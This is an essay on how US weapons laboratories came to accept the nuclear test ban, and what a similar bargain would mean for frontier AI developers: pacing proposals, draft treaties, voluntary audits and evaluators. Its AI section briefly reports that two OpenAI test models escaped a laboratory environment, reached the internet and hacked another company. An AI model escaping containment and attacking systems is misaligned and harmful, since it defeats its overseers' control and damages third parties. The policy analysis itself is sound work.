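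The argument for matching other countries' tests depends on what those countries gain from them. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that an American return to testing would mostly help Russia and China. The United States has carried out far more tests than the Soviet Union (715) or China (45), and has much better computers for using the results. If everyone tested openly, its rivals could catch up. This is a strong objection to full-scale tests, but it is weaker if Russia and China are already gaining some of that knowledge by testing in secret. Explosions small enough to hide would teach them much less, however.

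A test might also fail to improve anyone's bargaining position. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russia would respond in kind if others tested. Supporters could argue that the threat of a test might bring Russia and China to negotiate, but a US President who had already tested could no longer use that threat.

A test ordered for political reasons might also teach designers little. US policy since 2022 has been to be ready to explode a warhead from the existing stockpile within 36 months of an order, with "limited diagnostics", meaning few instruments. If the warhead exploded as expected, other governments would see that it worked, but the designers would learn much less about boosting than they did from the heavily instrumented tests of the 1980s.

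The readiness goal is to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months of starting preparations. If preparations had begun on the day of Trump's announcement, the first test would have come between October 2027 and October 2028. A National Academies panel found in 2012 that satisfying environmental, health and safety rules would take longer than the engineering. The President could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010, and relies on subcritical and other experiments to keep staff in practice.

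By August 2026, the administration's language had become more definite and went well beyond Wright's reassurance to Nevadans the previous November. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued at a Strategic Command symposium in Omaha that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing. He also said that testing, arms control and modernization reinforced one another.

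On 24 September, the thirtieth anniversary of the CTBT, the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium. Its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said Russia was still observing its own halt to testing but would have to respond if the United States or another signatory tested, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026). On 30 September, NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada that used only chemical explosives to imitate a muffled nuclear test (NNSA 2026).

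By early October 2026, nearly a year after the instruction, the United States had not carried out a nuclear explosion. The directors' next reports, due on 1 December, will be better evidence of how independent the directors are than the previous set, which was due only five weeks after Trump's post. The directors may have written much of that set before they knew he wanted tests, since in 2005 the directors had finished their reports by mid-October.

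## The 1999 Senate vote and whether consent was bought

President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in 1997. On 7 October 1999 the three laboratory directors had to defend their part of the 1995 bargain in public. All three told senators that the country could probably do without tests, but they attached conditions. Senators on both sides quoted them, and on 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

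### What the directors told the committee

The Senate Armed Services Committee (1999) had called a hearing on whether Stockpile Stewardship could adequately verify the safety and reliability of American warheads under a ban, so the directors did not have to say whether the treaty was a good idea. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who testified with them, argued for the treaty itself. He said that rejecting it would signal to would-be nuclear powers that it was "open season" for testing (International Information Programs, 1999).

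Bruce Tarter of Livermore was the most positive of the three. In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Tarter 1999), he wrote that a strongly supported program had an "excellent chance" of success but was "not a sure thing". The warheads had entered service with thorough test records, and nobody had seen signs of catastrophic aging. He worried more about time and money. The new tools had to be ready within about a decade, before the people with test experience left, but every year since it began, the program had received less than it requested. Recruitment had also become harder after a year of headlines about spying at the laboratories.

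John Browne of Los Alamos was confident that a "fully supported and sustained" program would work, but in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (Browne 1999) he said his confidence was falling each year. Budgets fell short of the plan, inspectors were finding more problems, and the government kept adding work, some of it without money. Los Alamos had found several problems that it would probably once have settled with a test, and had settled them all without one. Browne also asked what the "tripwire" for recommending a test should be, and said nobody had a definitive answer yet. This gap was important because Safeguard F, the withdrawal pledge, depended on a director knowing when to ask for a test.

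Paul Robinson of Sandia was the most critical, although Sandia had the least to lose from a ban. He had managed the weapons program at Los Alamos in the early 1980s and later negotiated the inspection rules that persuaded the Senate to approve the 150-kiloton treaty. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999), he argued that nobody could verify a zero-yield ban, and that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed while others tested below the level that monitors could detect. He advised senators not to accept limits that allowed this. Because he believed the CTBT did, he came close to advising against the treaty, though he said the decision was theirs.

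Robinson also described how the laboratories came to accept the ban. In August 1995, he said, the White House asked the directors, "What would it take to get you on-board?" and offered one provision after another to meet their concerns. The most important was Safeguard F. The directors kept insisting that stewardship might not be ready in time to deal with a serious fault and, "to our dismay, the White House agreed" to step back from the treaty in that case. He did not explain the dismay, but perhaps some directors had expected a refusal, which would have given them a reason to withhold their support. Robinson became Sandia's director only that month, so he may have seen just the end of the talks.

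He insisted that the directors had never agreed to a zero-yield ban without the safeguards, and he thought the government was already forgetting its commitments. The officials who had negotiated the safeguards had all left their posts, and budget officials answered requests with "everyone needs more money". He recalled that the government had promised in 1963 to stay ready for open-air tests, but had cut the budget for this by about half each year once that year's treaty was in force. He also regretted that the directors had not asked for a promise to maintain the factories, which later became one of the main reasons costs rose.

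### How senators used their words

The next day Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama cited a *New York Times* headline that said a test ban could impair nuclear safety. He told the Senate that the directors worked for the President and had come "on board" only after hard questioning. The debate is in the Congressional Record.

Joseph Biden of Delaware answered by reading from the hearing transcript. Senator Carl Levin had asked each director whether, given the safeguards, he would accept stewardship as a substitute for tests. Robinson said he would. Tarter said yes, after saying that he could testify only about stewardship and that the treaty was the senators' job. Browne said yes, if the government provided sustained resources and kept Safeguard F.

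John Warner of Virginia, who chaired the committee, read out an earlier exchange in which he had asked when the tools would be ready. Browne thought between 2005 and 2010, Tarter agreed, and Robinson guessed it would take 10 to 20 years. Warner wanted overwhelming evidence before the country gave up tests permanently.

Biden and Warner both quoted the directors fairly. The directors were willing to rely on stewardship but thought it was unfinished. Biden treated their willingness as support for the treaty, while Warner treated the unfinished tools as a reason to vote no.

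The Department of Energy released a joint statement from the directors that day, and Biden suspected that the newspaper article had prompted it. The directors said there could "never be a guarantee" that warheads would stay reliable indefinitely without tests, but that they were confident in a fully supported program. Both sides simplified the directors' position. Senator Barbara Boxer of California had already told a hearing that the laboratories "all support" the treaty, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2000). In a *Senate Floor Speech*, Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas argued that anything short of testing was not enough to assure reliability.

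Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, made the most effective use of the laboratories' words, drawing on what they had said in the 1980s, before their directors changed position. He repeated the findings of Livermore's 1987 report about defects that only tests had revealed, but did not mention Ray Kidder's reply to it. Tarter had submitted the report to senators two years earlier, according to the contents list of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997).

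### Why the treaty lost

Only four Republicans voted for the treaty. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, voted "present", and the treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, according to International Information Programs. More favorable testimony from three scientists would probably not have changed that many votes.

Party conflict was a large part of the reason the treaty was defeated. Eight months earlier, the Senate had acquitted Clinton in an impeachment trial that also divided it mostly by party. The Arms Control Association's *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the result less to the treaty's substance than to partisanship and its supporters' miscalculations. The association had campaigned for ratification, which gave it a motive to play down the objections. But the near party-line vote supports its view, since arguments about verification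 or reliability would not by themselves have divided senators so closely along party lines.

The treaty had also waited two years in Helms's committee when the Republican leaders offered to hold a vote after only 14 hours of debate. No senator blocked the offer, though any one of them could have. Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma pointed out that Clinton, his vice president and his Secretary of State had all been demanding prompt action. Biden complained that no committee had given the Senate a proper report. Warner told colleagues that the intelligence agencies were preparing a new estimate of how well they could monitor a ban, which they would finish only months after the vote.

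Many senators in both parties then favored a delay, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Helms offered one if Clinton asked in writing to withdraw the treaty and agreed that the Senate would not consider it again during Clinton's presidency. Clinton refused. According to the American Physical Society's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security*, supporters also strengthened Safeguard F during the talks around the vote, so that the President would resume testing, rather than only consider it, if the government could not certify a critical warhead without a test. This change did not win over enough Republicans.

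Opposition from former officials gave doubtful senators good reason to vote no. Helms counted six former Secretaries of Defense, four former national security advisers, four former directors of central intelligence and two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs among the treaty's opponents. Robert Barker, a former weapons designer who had advised three Secretaries of Defense, warned in *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker* (1999) against relying on stewardship alone. The serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, three of his predecessors and 32 Nobel laureates in physics supported the treaty. Senators who were not physicists could find eminent people on either side, which made it easier to vote with their party.

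Even so, opponents accepted the directors' judgment of the existing warheads. Many of them said they still supported the moratorium, and Warner saw "no technical urgency" to test. The directors had convinced most senators that the country did not need a test in 1999, but had not convinced them, or claimed, that it would never need one.

### Four explanations for the laboratories' consent

The usual explanations for the change of position in 1995 make different predictions.

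| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The government paid the laboratories | Directors consent when money and authority arrive, and waver when the money falls short |
| Better methods persuaded them | Consent follows technical results, and directors with no budget to defend agree |
| As contractors, they followed a decision already made | Directors object while the decision is open, then comply whatever they think |
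| The end of the Cold War removed the work that tests served | Opposition fades once nobody orders new warheads, with or without payment |

The best evidence that consent was bought is Robinson's account of officials asking what the directors wanted and then providing it. All three directors also tied their confidence to funding. The director of Livermore, which was getting about four fifths of the construction money, was the most optimistic, and Robinson, whose laboratory, Sandia, was getting the least, was the most critical. With only three laboratories this could easily be a coincidence, especially as Robinson had worked on verification for years. The Western States Legal Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, objected that the new machines would preserve the ability to design them, which would mean the laboratories gave up less than they seemed to.

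But President Kennedy's safeguards had not won over Livermore's director, who opposed the 1963 treaty. After 1996 the laboratories received less than they had asked for, yet no director withdrew his assurance. By October 1999 the directors had just sent their fourth yearly judgment that the country did not need to test. Robinson also called Safeguard F the most important concession "by far", and it cost no money. If the government bought the directors' consent, it did so partly by leaving open a possible return to testing.

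Siegfried Hecker, who led Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gave an account that suggests he went along with a decision already made. In *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told the historian Richard Rhodes in August 2001 that most of the directors, officials and commanders at a meeting in Omaha in the spring of 1995 wanted a yield limit of a few hundred tons. In early August 1995, two senior Energy Department officials telephoned him to say that Clinton had chosen zero. They described the safeguards and asked whether he would support the decision. Hecker said he would, but asked them not to present him as an advocate of the treaty. In Robinson's version, the White House drew up the safeguards to win the directors over, but Hecker credited them mostly to General John Shalikashvili and the Pentagon. Both could be right if officials consulted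 several people and each remembered his own part.

Robinson said much the same about the laboratories' public support for stewardship. The laboratories had called stewardship the best way they knew to maintain warheads without tests, but the government had told them to consider only a future without testing. Robinson said this made their statement "in some sense a tautology".

Obedience cannot fully explain the directors' positions, though, because directors had opposed sitting Presidents before, as Livermore's did in 1963 and both design laboratories' did in 1978. Robinson criticized the treaty while his own Energy Secretary was asking the Senate to approve it. Hecker also described a meeting, held while the decision was still open, at which Shalikashvili asked the directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the stockpile safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not say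 so, but that he could not promise the warheads would stay reliable without tests either. He believed that if the directors had said yes, the general would have recommended testing. Hecker may have overestimated his own influence, as Harold Agnew probably did about his meeting with Carter, but Shalikashvili did ask the directors, and they did not claim a need for tests that they could not prove.

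Better methods explain little about the first assurance, which came before most of the tools existed. Robinson said that even in 1999 nobody could prove that stewardship would work. That year Livermore's new supercomputer could perform 3.9 trillion operations a second, about 4% of the speed the program hoped to reach within five years. But some methods were already strong, particularly at Sandia, which had exposed parts of the W88 submarine warhead to radiation in six underground tests and more than 1,000 aboveground tests. Evidence from maintaining warheads without nuclear tests also accumulated quickly. In 1997 Hecker told Senator Jon Kyl about problems that Los Alamos had already solved without them. Results like these are a good explanation for why later directors kept giving the assurance.

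With the Cold War over, the directors had little left to fight for. Sidney Drell, who had led the JASON panel of 1995, argued in *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (1999) that the country had no technical need to test as long as it needed no new weapons. Hecker thought it unrealistic in the 1990s to expect a return to vigorous testing. Ideally he wanted both tests and a strong science program, but he thought he had to choose between the program and a few tests a year, and he preferred the program. He feared that a laboratory that only fired an occasional warhead would end up doing routine maintenance, without people who could solve a hard problem.

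The end of the Cold War alone did not lead the laboratories to accept a test ban. Their directors still saw uses for tests after nobody was ordering new designs. Livermore asked in 1992 for tests of a safer kind of warhead, and most participants in Omaha wanted a yield limit of a few hundred tons.

These explanations are more convincing together than separately. The end of the Cold War and the 1992 law had already taken away most of what the directors could have won by refusing. The payment then shaped how they accepted the ban, by giving them a program they could call a substitute, a formal way to ask for tests, and fewer reasons to fight in public. Clinton could probably have kept the moratorium without the directors' consent, but he wanted their consent to help win over the Senate.

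### France and Britain

France and Britain also stopped testing in the 1990s, with different arrangements for their laboratories. President François Mitterrand halted French tests in 1992. In June 1995 his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more, partly to collect data that French scientists wanted for judging warheads by simulation. France carried out six in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, despite protests around the world, and then closed its test site. Its simulation program was much like the American plan and included supercomputers, a giant laser near Bordeaux and a machine for X-raying mock implosions. The last tests provided data for a design with wide margins, which France later used in new warheads without further tests.

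The French laboratory therefore received a replacement program and a last series of tests, while the American laboratories received only the program. This counts against the idea that the end of the Cold War alone made tests unnecessary. It also gives some support to the technical argument for testing, because France had conducted about 200 tests, a fifth of the American total, and its scientists had less data to check their computer codes against. But they also had an institutional interest in a last series, and the tests don't show which reason mattered more to Chirac.

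Britain had almost no choice about joining the ban. It had tested jointly with the United States in Nevada since 1962, and last did so in November 1991. The 1992 law let the President allow Britain one test a year, counted against the American limit, but Clinton's extension of the moratorium in 1993 left Britain with nowhere to test. Britain joined the ban even though its scientists could not bargain with Congress and most of the heavy investment in new facilities at their laboratory, Aldermaston, came after 2005.

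The British case is the closest thing to an experiment in which a weapons laboratory lost its tests without payment, and it suggests that a laboratory can adjust before it gets much in return. But Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory, had access to American data and some American facilities under a 1958 agreement, so the United States indirectly paid for part of its adjustment. British scientists also had no equivalent of a Senate hearing at which to object.

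Britain and France had both ratified the CTBT before the US Senate voted, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Aftermath Of US Senate CTBT Rejection* (1999) records. Their governments could rely on parliamentary majorities, while Clinton needed a two-thirds majority in a Senate that the other party controlled. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that the other nuclear states that had endorsed the treaty were still making new weapons, so they had little reason to worry about an aging stockpile.

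### What retired directors said

Retired directors no longer had a laboratory's budget to protect, so their views help test whether consent was bought. The hearing record of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee lists a statement by former laboratory directors against the treaty. Helms quoted Roger Batzel, who had run Livermore in the 1970s and 1980s, as saying that an arsenal unable to keep up with a changing world was unlikely to remain much of a deterrent. Batzel was concerned about the loss of new designs, which even supporters of stewardship admitted that stewardship could not replace.

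Hecker moved the other way, and by 2001 he thought that resuming a testing program of six to ten shots a year would be a mistake because it would free China to test as well. He argued that Russia already had all the weapons it needed, while China had far fewer and could learn a great deal from testing. He saw the freeze on China's program as the treaty's main benefit. He had kept such views out of his official advice because many people could offer them to a President, but only three could tell a President that the country would lose confidence in its warheads without tests. Some supporters of testing had accused him of betrayal for not fighting the ban, but he told Rhodes that he would do the same again.

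Hecker supported the treaty more strongly after he left office, which is evidence against the idea that the government had only bought the directors' support while they were in office. He still spent half his time on plutonium research at Los Alamos, though, and that work served stewardship. The treaty's retired opponents may have been more independent of the program, but most had led their laboratories when tests were routine and had never had to judge warheads without them, while Hecker had done both.

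Hecker thought the 1999 hearing had gone wrong. Browne testified much as Hecker would have, but Robinson's criticism set the tone, and people came away believing that the directors opposed the treaty. Hecker believed this made the treaty easier to defeat. He also blamed the Clinton administration for failing to prepare.

### Acceptance without ratification

The bargain outlasted the Senate's vote. On 14 October Richardson announced a review of stewardship and said the yearly certification was going well, according to International Information Programs' *Richardson Statement on Nuclear Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1999). Congress kept funding stewardship. In January 2001 Shalikashvili, by then retired, sent Clinton a report in favor of the treaty, but the incoming Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said the new administration would not ask the Senate to approve it in that session. Powell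 had endorsed the treaty before the 1999 vote. That April Browne told senators in his *Laboratory Report* (2001) that nobody could guarantee stewardship would succeed.

The laboratories therefore kept what they had gained, whether or not the treaty took effect. It would have been unreasonable to make their funding depend on the vote, because the directors could not guarantee the 67 Senate votes needed for ratification and the warheads needed maintenance in any case. In return, the government got a halt to testing that no director has publicly asked it to end. That is a considerable achievement, because much of the laboratories' earlier resistance rested on the claim that a halt could not last.

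The moratorium and safeguards are also less secure than a treaty, because a President can end the moratorium and the safeguards are binding only where Congress has put them into law. Other governments got no lasting commitment from the United States either. Russia and China said after the vote that they still intended to ratify. Russia did so in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. China never ratified. The Arms Control Association judged in *Looking Back* (2004) that the vote had slowed efforts to bring the treaty into force and stalled wider arms control.

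The conditions that won over the directors also made their support less useful in the Senate. Safeguard F reassured them because it allowed for stewardship failing, but opponents could quote it as an admission that it might. Appeals for steady funding reminded senators that a later Congress might cut it. To endorse the treaty more firmly, the directors would have had to claim more confidence than they had, which would have damaged the technical credibility that made their support valuable.

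Without the treaty in force, the United States also cannot demand an inspection on another country's territory, which the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* counted among the losses in 1999. Robinson had doubted that such inspections would achieve much. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each one, and he did not expect a guilty country to let inspectors catch it. But when American officials accused China in 2026 of testing in secret, they could not ask the council to vote on an inspection.

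## What a similar bargain would mean for AI organizations

Some people who want governments to limit AI development now cite nuclear arms control, including limits on testing, as a precedent. Like weapons designers, AI researchers would lose work under a limit and are among the few people who can tell politicians whether it is sensible. The politics are almost reversed, though. In 1995 President Clinton wanted a ban and had to win over the laboratories. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump refused.

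### Which organizations would shrink

An AI agreement would probably limit training, in which thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. The largest training runs produce frontier models, the most capable of their day.

Private companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, do most frontier AI development and would lose the most from a limit on the largest training runs. Military and intelligence agencies would lose access to better models and perhaps some training programs of their own, but much of their work is secret, so outsiders cannot say how much they would lose. Government laboratories have a smaller stake. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, draws on its laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, to build AI systems for science. Most scientific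 models need far less computing than frontier models, so the limit would not affect them.

The US government also wants progress for its own sake. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) summarizes Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 as directing the government to work with companies to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities".

### Test bans as a precedent for AI

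The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), has published a full draft treaty. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would measure training runs in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

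- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would prohibit training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

The draft's limit is much stricter than the 150-kiloton ceiling of 1974, and for frontier developers it is closer to a comprehensive ban. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already in public use, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum.

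A talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites as precedents the US–Soviet agreements that stopped "certain kinds of testing". It also discusses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let countries that gave up nuclear weapons keep access to nuclear power as a kind of compensation. Schwab's study for a research program at Uppsala University examines whether AI agreements could have counterparts to the events that trigger action under nuclear treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the aims of such agreements and how countries might leave them, cites treaties on missiles and the ozone layer. These comparisons are mostly about what governments promise one another. Stockpile Stewardship, which dealt with the people a ban would put out of work, has had little part in them.

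The inducements that Scher and colleagues describe are likewise for governments. Countries that joined could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and those that refused could face sanctions. Companies could keep running existing models, but industry and financial markets would still bear costs, which Scher and colleagues consider justified.

The draft treaty's limits on research would go further than any test ban. Under the CTBT, a Livermore designer may still model a new weapon on a computer. The draft treaty would prohibit some research on AI algorithms, and inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Anyone who wanted to give AI researchers substitute work would first have to decide which research was still legal.

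### What the developers say

Weapons designers mostly defended their work as necessary for the country, whereas AI developers more often warn the public about theirs. Anthropic's prospectus, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares, mentions "catastrophic existential risks to humanity", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

Staff wrote that July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" this work. The published list had 1,171 names and later grew past 1,300, according to *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an article by Fist and Khan, analysts at the Institute for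 Progress, a Washington think tank.

A recent accident had made the request more urgent. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). OpenAI and Anthropic both told CNN that they supported the idea of pacing.

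The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that this distinction allowed so many people to sign, including those who doubted that anyone should act yet. The signers disagreed about much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

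Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. In September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), writing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because of the OpenAI incident. He still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", as he wrote two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026).

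None of this amounts to accepting a ban as the laboratories did. The laboratory directors said that the world could do without tests, but no head of a leading developer has said the same of more capable models. Amodei's position is closer to that of Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, who in 1958 could tolerate a halt that might end.

Like the case for clean bombs, the developers' argument for continuing depends on further work making the technology safer. Amodei argues that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. AI developers have a better reason to use what they learn about safety than the armed services had to adopt clean bombs, because customers do not want models that cheat or attack other systems. Competition could still push developers to release a model too soon.

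Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested an arrangement that resembles the partial test ban of 1963. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Moving nuclear tests underground removed the fallout, but withholding models would do much less about AI's dangers, because the models that escaped in July were still in testing.

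### Conditions for consent

The laboratories' main conditions in 1995 were a funded program and a way to resume testing. Leaders of AI developers have mostly asked for protection from rivals. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. He also wants limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

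These conditions address a real weakness, since a slowdown might increase the danger if it let a less careful developer overtake the others. They would also help American companies compete with Chinese ones, even if the slowdown achieved nothing. The 1963 safeguard on detecting Soviet tests had a similar side benefit for Los Alamos and Sandia, which built the detectors.

Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Permission to coordinate would cost the government no money, but it would be worth a great deal to companies already in the lead. If officials wrote the limits carelessly, a few developers could keep the market to themselves and prevent smaller ones from catching up.

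Safeguard F allowed a return to testing, whereas Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that it could not do so safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. John Browne had raised a similar question in 1999 about when to ask for a test. Anthropic's problem is harder, because a laboratory director who missed the signs of a faulty warhead would leave the country with a weapon that might not work, while a developer who missed the signs of a dangerous model might not be able to correct the mistake.

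### Substitute work

Stewardship gave weapons scientists hard problems to replace the ones they lost. Instead of building more capable models, AI researchers could study how to make models safe, evaluate what they can do, and maintain the ones already in use. Developers already employ people to do all three, so nobody would have to invent a field, as Victor Reis partly did in 1993.

Anthropic tried a small version of this bargain in late 2026. It postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The total does not show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that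 a developer can give staff useful work during a pause.

Anthropic's delay is weak evidence about a long halt, because staff expected to begin training in January, or soon after if the company extended the delay. The Bethe panel's warning about the weapons groups concerned a halt that staff believed was permanent. We do not know whether AI researchers would stay for years without building anything more capable. Some do seem to care about more than capability, since Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. But he was describing people who chose his company, where they could have both the practices and the new models.

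Maintaining trained models would take less work than maintaining warheads. A model is a file of numbers, which does not corrode and can be copied perfectly. The remaining work would be finding and blocking new ways that people attack or misuse the model. A government could therefore freeze a set of models more easily than a stockpile, but it would have less maintenance work to offer the people who made them.

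Safety research offers much more work, and the comparison with stewardship is weakest here. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) supports the treaty partly because the taboo on testing makes it harder to develop more advanced warheads. Weapons scientists could therefore learn a great deal from lasers and computers, but they couldn't turn most of it into a new type of weapon that the armed services would trust.

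AI research has no such barrier. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, and tests that reveal its mistakes show developers what to improve. Amodei describes current models as a "gold mine" of insight into both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If governments paid developers to do safety research, some of the money would probably produce more capable models, unless a separate limit on training prevented it.

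Developers face a similar problem with their tools because they use their newest models to help build the next ones, a process they call recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times. On 30 November Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model for research on future models' capabilities. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

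Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that, once self-improvement took off, six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The shorter wait may be useful as a trial, because the company would practice keeping a new model away from one kind of work. But it is far too short for the alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) that Amodei hopes to do in an extra year or two.

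### Who would certify AI models

The laboratory directors gained a formal role in judging whether the country needed to test. Three voluntary arrangements from 2026 give someone a similar role in judging AI.

| Arrangement | Who judges | What they judge | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment of warheads | The laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces | Whether each type works and needs a test | Law; Congress receives the reports unaltered |
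| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | New frontier models before release | Voluntary for companies |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Each company's own team, an outside auditor and a committee of its board | Whether the company's safety controls work | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside specialists with access like that of employees | Whether the company follows its safety practices, and how its models and training behave | Voluntary |

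The executive order shows how easily such a role can shrink. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had advised him on AI, and that the final order cut the period to 30 days. Trump had told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, according to Fortune (2026). The developers and their investors evidently have good access to the White House, as Teller did in 1957.

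Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers as controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed that laws might eventually make sense. But the accord has no government-appointed auditor or standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things.

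Embedded evaluators could do more, because they would see how a company trains its models and not only the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. But Mowshowitz reports that the companies are not giving evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. Red teams at the weapons laboratories had enough access but too little money. Mowshowitz also thinks a company could write a risk report that meets a legal requirement but reveals little.

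Certifying weapons also differs from evaluating AI models because the United States has already stopped nuclear testing, while AI developers are still building more capable models. A laboratory director who finds a serious fault in a weapon can ask for an exception to the halt, whereas an evaluator who finds one in a model can ask the developer to stop. Under a ban on large training runs, somebody would instead have to judge when it was safe to resume. Scher and colleagues propose a ban that would last until people could develop superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades. If the developers' own experts made that judgment, they would be deciding when their employers could return to their most profitable work.

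### The money

The weapons laboratories had one customer, the federal government, which could cancel their orders and pay them to do something else. The government could forbid Anthropic to train a model, but it could not redirect the company just by changing what it bought. No single customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the top five together supplied about a quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year.

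The sums are also much larger for AI. The stewardship plan that followed Clinton's promise averaged about $6.6 billion a year in 2025 dollars, excluding tritium. Anthropic took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Kahawatungu reports, which would come to about $46 billion over a year. Anthropic's prospectus left its own annualized revenue figure blank. An agreement would also affect other developers.

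A government would not have to replace all this revenue, because Anthropic could go on selling its existing models. It might save money for a while by not training new ones. Investors would lose expected growth. In late October some of them valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). That price makes little sense unless they expect the company to grow for years. If the valuation fell by a tenth, investors would lose $150 billion, more than the whole 14-year stewardship plan even after inflation.

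Long-term contracts are another obstacle. The prospectus lists roughly $637 billion in agreements to buy computing, by Kahawatungu's count. If an agreement stopped large training runs, Anthropic could use some of those chips to serve customers, but might have to pay for others it no longer needed. Its suppliers would therefore also have reasons to oppose a limit. Livermore's suppliers never had nearly as much at stake in nuclear tests.

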